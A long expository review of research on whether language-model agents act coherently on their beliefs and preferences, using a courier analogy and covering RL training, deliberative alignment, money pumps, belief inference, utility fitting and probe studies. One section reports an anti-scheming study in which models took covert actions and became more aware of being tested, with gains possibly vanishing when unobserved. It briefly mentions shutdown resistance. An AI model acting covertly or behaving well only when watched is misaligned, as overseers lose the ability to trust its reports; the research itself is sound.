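Reinforcement learning changes what an agent does by making the choices that led to high rewards more probable. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) used it on models that often worked out the right choice and then made a different one.

Their main test was a game with up to 20 coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, which the player does not know, and the player has 50 presses. Pressing only the best button so far risks missing a better one. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) deals with this by giving each button a score:

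score = average payment so far + α √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of the current press, N is how many times the player has pressed that button, and α is a constant. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed, and a button the player has never pressed has an infinite score. The player presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button in about 90% of presses. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. For instance, it could calculate that an untried purple button had the highest score and still press the green one. Stronger wording, including a hint that a button with an infinite score is always better than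 the others, gave similar results.

They then trained two smaller models from the same family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Before each press, the model wrote its reasoning and named a button. The training program gave it the button's reward, subtracted 5 if it named no valid button, and adjusted the weights to make reasoning and choices that led to high rewards more probable. The tests used games the models had not trained on.

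Before training, the smaller model tried about 40% of the buttons when there were ten. Training raised this by 12 percentage points and brought the model's score closer to that of always pressing the best button. A bonus of 1 for trying a new button raised the share it tried to about 70%. At noughts and crosses, training raised the smaller model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The larger model's results were less clear, and in at least one of the button games it did better without the training.

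Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the two smaller ones, which had trouble calculating the scores. A small model that tries more buttons after training may be acting on its reasoning more often, or it may just have learned to try more buttons.

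In another experiment, they trained the small model to imitate a program that follows UCB. They trained one version on the program's calculations and choices, and another on the choices alone. Both came close to the program's performance. The second version wrote down no scores, so its success doesn't show whether its actions fit its beliefs.

Rewarding outcomes has a related weakness. If the courier reasons badly but arrives on time by luck, the reward strengthens the bad reasoning along with the route. This should average out over many deliveries, since good reasoning succeeds more often, but only if the deliveries vary enough for the bad reasoning to fail. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, a 2026 paper, selects whole series of decisions in which the model did nearly as well as the best choices would have, trains the model on them and repeats this. The method relies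 less on any single lucky choice, but it still selects reasoning by its results.

### Training a model to reason over a policy

Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to recall a written policy and reason about it before answering. Developers first give a model the policy with each request and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, grades these, and the developers keep the best. They then train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, with the policy removed. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with answers scored by a grader that is given the policy but not the reasoning.

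Putting a policy in a model's prompt affects its answers only while the policy is there. If I is the policy, c the rest of the context and r an answer, the model answers with probabilities p_θ(r | c, I), where θ is its weights. In deliberative alignment, developers use the policy as a premise to generate example answers, then train the model on the best of them. This produces new weights θ′ such that p_θ′(r | c) resembles those answers even though the policy is no longer in the context. A courier trained this way on "Check every height limit" would recall the rule and compare the heights without a reminder in its prompt.

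The most thorough test of whether this extends to new situations came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues reported training two OpenAI models to reason about a policy against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In situations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

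These are large reductions, but Schoen and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures were serious. The trained models also said more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test. A courier could likewise learn to check height limits mainly on trips that look like tests.

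### Whether pressure to succeed is enough

Some writers think that developers need not aim for coherence at all, because incoherent agents waste resources and any strong pressure to succeed will remove the waste. Their usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose the courier prefers a tunnel pass to a ferry ticket, a bridge permit to a tunnel pass, and a ferry ticket to a bridge permit. It will pay 50p for each exchange it prefers. A trader who knows this makes three offers:

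| Exchange | Courier gives | Courier receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Ferry ticket | £10.00 |
| 1 | Ferry ticket and 50p | Tunnel pass | £9.50 |
| 2 | Tunnel pass and 50p | Bridge permit | £9.00 |
| 3 | Bridge permit and 50p | Ferry ticket | £8.50 |

The courier now has its original ticket and £1.50 less. After 20 exchanges it has no money. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that looks ahead could refuse the first offer, though Wlodek Rabinowicz has devised a series of offers that exploits even some agents that do look ahead. If training rewards the courier for the money it has left, it should make these exchanges less likely.

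The argument assumes that the courier cares only about tickets and money. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. A courier that enjoyed trading might consider £1.50 a fair price for three exchanges. So we can call the loss a mistake only if we already have a view of what the courier wants.

Writers on AI often support the argument with theorems, such as the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, which economists call utility. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that such theorems do not show that agents who break the conditions will lose anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes only agents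 that meet the conditions, so a claim that other agents will lose something needs a separate argument, such as the money pump.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the condition that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the courier has no preference between a ferry ticket and a tunnel pass, and adding £1 to the ferry ticket doesn't change this. If it were indifferent, the extra pound would make it prefer the ticket, so its preferences are incomplete. It might then trade a ferry ticket and £1 for the tunnel pass, and later trade the pass for a ferry ticket alone, losing £1 for nothing.

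But the courier can avoid this without completing its preferences. Thornley's rule is that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The courier has already given up the ticket with £1, so it refuses to swap the tunnel pass for the ticket alone. The rule requires the agent to remember its past choices, which is easy to program.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent still misses opportunities. They picture it as a committee whose members can each veto a change. One member of the courier's committee might care about speed and another about cost. If each will sometimes have the chance to gain a lot while the other loses a little, both do better on average by agreeing beforehand not to veto such changes. The courier would then trade time for money at a fixed rate, so its preferences would be more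 complete. This is a plausible reason for an agent to change, but it applies only if the agent expects such opportunities and can bind its later choices.

Katja Grace argued in 2021, without relying on any theorem, that if incoherence tends to leave an agent worse off, it creates a pressure towards coherence, even if no agent ever becomes perfectly coherent. This seems right, but the strength of the pressure depends on what happens in training. Cyclic preferences do no harm if no trader exploits them, and a courier that loses money to one trader may learn to refuse that trader's third offer while keeping its cyclic preferences. Developers can also train agents away from coherence. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, in the hope that such agents will not resist being switched off.

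Money pumps also concern only how an agent's preferences fit together. A courier could rank every ticket, pass and permit without a cycle and still drive to a bridge it believes is closed. That mistake costs far more than 50p and can happen on any delivery, so rewards for arriving on time directly discourage it. But they discourage it only for closures that occur in training and that the courier could have known about. If every simulated closure comes with a detour sign at the junction, the courier can earn full reward by following the signs, without using its belief about the bridge.

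## The view that having beliefs already requires being roughly coherent

A courier that earns full reward by following detour signs never uses its belief about the bridge, and some philosophers would deny that it has such a belief. They hold interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires only if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it does. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can work out what a speaker believes without assuming that her beliefs are mostly consistent and true. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move.

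Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to language models in 2025. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Carroll's dialogue assumes that the Tortoise can believe A and B before it draws any conclusion from them. An interpretationist would doubt this. Someone who believes that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing will, for instance, measure only one of them when she needs the length of both. If the Tortoise never did anything like this, the hypothesis that it believes A and B would predict only that it says so, and a parrot can say things without believing them. On this view, the Tortoise must already be somewhat coherent to have beliefs at all, so Achilles would not need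 to add coherence to them.

Carroll's Tortoise is mostly rational. It follows Achilles' arguments, gives apt replies and counts its steps, all of which takes inference, so its refusal to conclude Z is an exception. Interpretationists have to allow exceptions because people do hold inconsistent beliefs and abandon their own plans. They therefore require only rough coherence, which also avoids the difficulty Korsgaard's account of willing an end has in explaining failure to take the means.

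### Whether this only renames the problem

An engineer may find this view unhelpful. She thought her courier had a belief that didn't fit its plan. On this view it lacked the belief, but the van is still at the barrier. To give the courier the belief, she needs the same process that would have made its plan fit the belief.

An interpretationist can reply that the new description changes where the engineer should look. Even a meaningful sentence in the courier's context is not enough to show a belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a model's novel text may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. To find out what the courier believes, the engineer has to try it on many tasks. She can ask when the parcel will arrive and which way to send an ambulance, and offer a bet on the bridge. If every response except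 the route fits the belief that the bridge is closed, the fault is probably in the route planner. If hardly any responses fit, checking routes will leave most of the problem unfixed.

If interpretationists are right, engineers also can't give a system beliefs first and add coherence later, because a system that draws no conclusions has no beliefs. But a courier that acts on its beliefs 99 times in 100 would easily count as having them, and it might still drive to the bridge on the hundredth trip. The view gives engineers a better way to diagnose the courier, but it doesn't guarantee that the courier will act on its beliefs on any particular trip.

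Other philosophers think that having beliefs takes more than behaving as those beliefs would predict. If a van followed a long list of routes from a sensible dispatcher, we could easily predict its movements from the dispatcher's beliefs, even if nothing in the van represented a bridge. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make coherence one requirement for an internal state to count as a belief, partly because a belief should stay the same when a claim is rephrased. They hold that coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs. For example, a model's record of what a fictional detective thinks could also be perfectly coherent.

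### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

Decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from choices. Suppose an agent accepts a bet that pays £1 if the bridge is closed and costs £2 if it is open, but refuses the same bet when the cost is £3. If it maximises expected money, its degree of belief that the bridge is closed lies between 2/3 and 3/4. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, cites Leonard Savage's more general result that agents with sufficiently coherent preferences act as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which one can call their beliefs. Neither Savage's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's shows whether a language model is coherent.

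Smolin and Wilder test this by experiment. They treat a belief as a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which each of a model's answers reflects imperfectly. If the model acts as if it had a belief, they should be able to estimate z from some of its answers and predict the others. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- The model received a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
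- The model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- The model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

They asked the model for 16 outputs per case. Three reported a probability: as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of the remaining questions, four gave a probability above which the model should answer yes, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

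For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability that the model answers yes (a_j = 1) is given by

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), and β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j, which gives its decision threshold. The size of β_j determines how sharply it switches. In the table, both decisions have a threshold of about 0.27:

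| Degree of belief z | Chance of "yes" if α = β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if α = β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% | 1% |
| 0.27 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 98% |

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the numerical reports vary around z, which fixes the scale. They estimated α and β for each decision from one group of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

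They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs (R²). Less capable models scored much lower, because their decisions followed the inferred belief only weakly. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves did not improve the predictions.

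A model can score highly even if its decisions don't fit its beliefs, because each question has its own α and β. For example, a model that consistently screened patients above 40% when told to screen above 10% would be easy to predict. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the thresholds they inferred with the ones in the instructions. They also described the same decision in three ways. A bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when 2p ≥ 1 − p, which means the probability of illness, p, is at least 1/3. Telling the model that missing an illness is twice as bad as a needless screening gives the same threshold, as does stating 33.3% directly.

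Weaker models used different thresholds for these equivalent descriptions, and often bet only at a higher probability. The higher thresholds might reflect aversion to risk, but a courier whose threshold changed with the description could avoid a doubtful bridge in one conversation and cross it in another. Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail. In the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared and the thresholds matched the instructions most closely. Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate on a kind of description or an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used for fitting.

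For the best models, a single question about probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive success. An operator could therefore learn a lot about such a model's belief just by asking. But she would have to ask the agent while it is running, since its reasoning can change what it believes. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

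These are the clearest results in favour of describing capable models as having beliefs. A sceptic could accept them all and still deny that a language model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The results also show little about long plans, because every question had two possible states and required one answer, with the relevant facts in the same prompt. A courier has to take the message about the bridge into account for an hour while it plans, drives and deals with customers. The 16 outputs don't test whether an agent's intentions are compatible with one another, or whether it adopts the means to its ends.

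### Reports that no rational agent could believe

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a stricter test than Smolin and Wilder, who treat a reported probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief. Yamin and colleagues ask whether the report could be the belief itself. According to the abstract, their study gives "falsifiable conditions" under which no rational agent could truly hold the reported probabilities. The study's earlier title, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, was *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*

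One condition is that the model's report must include everything it knows about the patient's illness that affects its decision. For example, a model might report a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, but diagnose 50 as ill and 50 as well. If 20 of the first 50 turn out to be ill and only 10 of the others, the model's decisions used information missing from its reports. The other condition is that as the reported probability of illness rises, the model must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

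Neither condition requires the researcher to know what the agent wants, and both allow some randomness in the agent's choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that the reports and decisions match those of some nearly rational agent if and only if both conditions hold. Both are needed because a model that reported and acted entirely at random would meet the condition about information. A clever enough deceiver could meet both conditions while misreporting its beliefs.

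They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and could decline to diagnose. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the condition about information, though most of the failures were small. Knowing the model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others. Choices generally changed in the right direction as the reported probability rose, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke that condition.

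The models did worse at keeping their probabilities consistent with one another. If 40% of patients exercise, and the risk of diabetes is 10% for them and 30% for the rest, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The models' answers often broke this rule by much more than a statistical program's answers, which Yamin and colleagues used for comparison. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well here, so the ability to keep beliefs consistent with one another is partly separate from the ability to act in line with them.

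Models can also act sensibly on beliefs about themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to take on contracts. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

If coherence comes with having beliefs and desires, and capable models increasingly seem to have them, coherence might grow with capability without anyone aiming for it. The most-discussed evidence for this concerns preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome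 x varies around an average μ_x with variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 69% of the time. The better this formula fits all the choices, the more nearly they follow a single ranking.

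The fit improved as models got larger. Cyclic preferences, which would make a courier vulnerable to a money pump, became rarer and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the quarter that random choices would produce. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. In 20 short scenarios, larger models were more likely to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good outcome, which is at least related to caring about means. In answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

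Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Someone who really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. After checking the order of the versions with people and another language model, they kept 100 sets of seven. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share that each model passed:

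| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest did not do best. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is very strict. A model that chose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time would fail because of the small dip from 50% to 48%. The low scores therefore do not show that the models' preferences are mostly disordered, but they do count against the claim that larger models are reliably more coherent, since every model faced the same test.

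In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of the models' further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

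Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8%. They also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since their entries won only 40.5% against entries with no sponsor when it was something harmful. An interpretationist should therefore treat the fitted utilities as at best weak evidence of desires, because they predict what a model will choose in a questionnaire but not how hard it will work.

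*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers questioned them. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that greater size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased the number of logical failures.

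Jhaveri and colleagues still conclude that coherence improves with scale and with training. The case for training is stronger. Scale seems to help with some kinds of coherence, but developers often change the data, the training and the amount of reasoning along with the size, so comparing generations of models cannot isolate the effect of size.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. They ask whether a model that gets a task wrong does so in the same way each time. Their method divides the average error over repeated attempts into two parts:

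error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Three courier vans that should arrive at 17:00 illustrate this, with errors in squared minutes:

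| Arrival times | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:20 every day | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 16:40 on half the days, 17:20 on the others | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 17:00 on half the days, 17:20 on the others | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The last van has half the error of the first but a higher error-incoherence. A model can therefore become more accurate while also becoming more incoherent in this sense.

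Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more inconsistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases.

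Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

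Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. This method could help a courier estimate a journey time but not drive the route, because it cannot drive five routes and average them. Hägele and colleagues expect capable systems on long tasks to cause something like an industrial accident more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. This prediction goes further than their experiments, which used tasks with a clear right answer and training goals they considered well specified. They worry that systematic error would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing.

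### Why the answers differ

The studies measure at least four things:

| Study | What counts as coherent | Whether it rises with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | One degree of belief predicts many answers about a case | Yes |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices among fixed outcomes follow one ranking | Yes |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improving an option never makes the model choose it less often | Not with size among GPT-5.4 models |
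| Hägele and colleagues | Errors are the same from one attempt to the next | On easy tasks, but not on the hardest |

All four results could be true of the same model. It might estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease at 20% and screen her whenever the instructions set a threshold below that. It might also rank a list of outcomes without cycles, make mistakes when someone rewrites one of them, and fail at a long programming task in a different way each time.

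Error-incoherence has the least to do with whether an agent's beliefs, goals and plans fit together. A courier that on every trip drives to a bridge it believes is closed scores 0 because its error is consistent, even though its plan conflicts with its belief. Another courier might choose at random between the tunnel and the ferry each morning and carry out its choice without a fault. Its arrival times would vary, but its plan would fit its beliefs every day.

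Smolin and Wilder's measure is closer, because it connects what a model believes with what it decides. But a courier's decision can follow predictably from its belief and still be bad by the courier's own standards. Detecting that requires estimating how much the courier loses by its choice, which is the belief-action gap.

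## Whether language model agents act on the information they hold

A courier agent that drives to a closed bridge may never have received the message about the closure, or it may have the message and not use it. Telling it that the bridge is closed is likely to help only in the first case. Its behavior is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence of what information it holds.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a gap between belief and action inside a small language model. They estimated what the model believed and valued, then calculated how much it lost by each choice.

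### Dividing the loss

Suppose an agent needs a key and believes it is to the left with probability 0.8 and to the right with probability 0.2. Finding the key is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, but the agent goes right.

Going right has an expected value of 0.2, and going left would have had 0.8. An agent that knew where the key was before it moved would always get 1, so this agent's expected regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of this, the belief-action gap, because it did not take the best action by its own belief. It would have lost the other 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which Okcu and colleagues call the value of perfect state information, even if it had gone left, because the key might have been on the right.

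In general, let V(s, a) be the value to the agent of the result of action a in state s, let a₀ be the action it takes, and let E be the average over the states it considers possible, weighted by its belief:

- regret = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a₀)]
- belief-action gap = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a₀)]
- value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

The regret is the sum of the gap and the value of perfect information, and more information can reduce only the value of perfect information. If the agent became certain that the key was on the left and still went right, the value of perfect information would fall from 0.2 to 0, but the gap would rise from 0.6 to 1.

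### A grid with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9-by-9 grid in which it had to pick up a key to open a locked door blocking the way to the goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text and whether it had the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It reasoned with no length limit and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 attempts totaling 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose each move before any reasoning.

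They estimated its beliefs with probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as whether the agent has the key, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They inferred its values from its own moves, by assuming that the agent is more likely to make a move the more it values the resulting state:

P(a | s) = exp(V(s, a)) / Σ exp(V(s, a′))

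The denominator sums over all four moves. If one move leads to a state worth 0.467 more than another, the agent is about 1.6 times as likely to make it.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
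| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Over all decisions, the gap between the model's moves and its estimated beliefs made up 69% of the regret before reasoning and 46% after it. Reasoning narrowed this gap even though the beliefs became vaguer. In states the probes had not been trained on, the location probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so the improvement can't have come from a sharper estimate of where the agent was.

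The gap narrowed when models reasoned before acting. This gives some support to the view that training can make agents coherent, since models learn to reason at length through training. Schmied and colleagues saw a similar gap in their button-pressing models and tried to close it with further training. But reasoning did not eliminate the gap, even in the 2,465 decisions in which every probe was right both times. In those decisions, it fell from 0.514 to 0.288.

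### How good the estimates are

A probe can find information that the rest of the model never uses. Similarly, an inspector could learn where a bridge is from a map in a courier's glove compartment, even if the courier never opened the map. An interpretationist would not say that the courier believes what the map shows. They might also say that a large gap between what the probes find and how the model acts only shows that Okcu and colleagues have mistaken something else for the model's belief. Okcu and colleagues accept that their probes establish what can be decoded from the model, not what it believes.

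The value of perfect information is also hard to interpret here, because the model had the whole grid in its prompt and could always look up its position. The post-reasoning probes read the activations for the last three pieces of reasoning text, when the model may have been representing its chosen move more than its location. Part of the rise from 0.214 to 0.314 may therefore be uncertainty in the probes.

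The value model is the weakest part of the study. It predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. It is also partly circular, because it infers the agent's values from its actions. A courier that drove to the barrier every day would seem to value being there, and its gap would be close to zero. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values to the moves made before and after reasoning, so the gap may have fallen partly because the later values fit the later moves better.

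One of their control tests avoids this circularity by training the same kind of value model, on a different set of grids, to predict the shortest route instead of the agent's own moves. This model predicted the right move 96.0% of the time, while the model trained on the agent's moves predicted the agent's moves 45.4% of the time. The activations seem to contain enough information to choose good moves, though a model trained on correct answers may have learned to work out part of the route itself.

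The main results come from one small model and one layout. The evidence that the gap shrank is stronger than the evidence for how much it shrank, because it shrank in every subset of decisions and with several settings of the value model.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Some failures can be detected without a value model. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When they gave the model the same grid again and asked whether the cell in that direction was a wall, it answered correctly all three times.

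The model answered these questions separately from the original decision, so being asked may have led it to work out something it hadn't worked out while moving. But the information was in its prompt, and the model was able to use it. The failure resembles that of the courier that answers correctly when asked whether the van fits through the tunnel but doesn't check while planning. Three cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

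These cases favour a separate checker. Before each move, a program could ask the model whether the chosen direction is blocked, and refuse the move if the model says yes. On 33 states that the researchers selected for studying failures, the model answered 93.9% of the questions about walls correctly. A program could look up the walls in this grid without asking the model, but asking might also work where nobody has a list of obstacles.

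A model's stated choice also depends on when it is asked. For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose at once. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The settling point can be identified only afterwards, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it switched again later in 8.9% of cases.

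Few of the changes in the model's preferences happened because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. The researchers asked it six questions at each point, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The questions didn't cover the route to the goal, so the model may have changed its mind about that.

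### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such cases, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they added. It gave its original move for that prompt an average of 0.13 to 0.17. The borrowed reasoning influenced the choice more than the grid did, even though the grid was still in the prompt.

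Adding a single sentence could have nearly the same effect. The researchers phrased it as the model's own second thoughts, saying that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

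Text can therefore change what the model does. This seems to give only limited support to the view that instructions are enough, because the added sentence stated the conclusion instead of telling the model to check anything, and a wrong sentence would influence the model about as much.

An instruction that left the inference to the model was much less effective. When Okcu and colleagues told the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning, its choice changed in 5.8% of cases, and to the intended move in only 1.0%. The test was harsh because the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning again.

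Changing the activations directly had little effect. Adding a pattern that the researchers had associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from these activations, but could not reliably control its choice by changing them. They point out that other layers or other kinds of change might work. A programmer who wants to strengthen the link between belief and action in a trained model would first have to find where to change it.

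### Games with stated payoffs

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses games that award points, so the researchers did not have to infer what their agents valued. In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B, and the pair of choices determines their points. The agent is shown all the payoffs and the previous rounds, and is told to reply with only the letter of its next choice. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the agent has to estimate from the opponent's past choices.

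Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read this estimate of the opponent from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They then calculated the best choice against that kind of opponent. In about 95% of games, this choice would have earned more than the model's own play. Some of these gains were small, but on average the models fell well short. On a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect play scores 100%, Llama scored 34.4%. Acting on the decoded estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

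This is good evidence for having a language model estimate the situation and an ordinary program choose what to do. BDI agents already divide the work this way. The division is easy in a game with two choices and a table of payoffs, but a courier rarely has a table that covers everything it might do.

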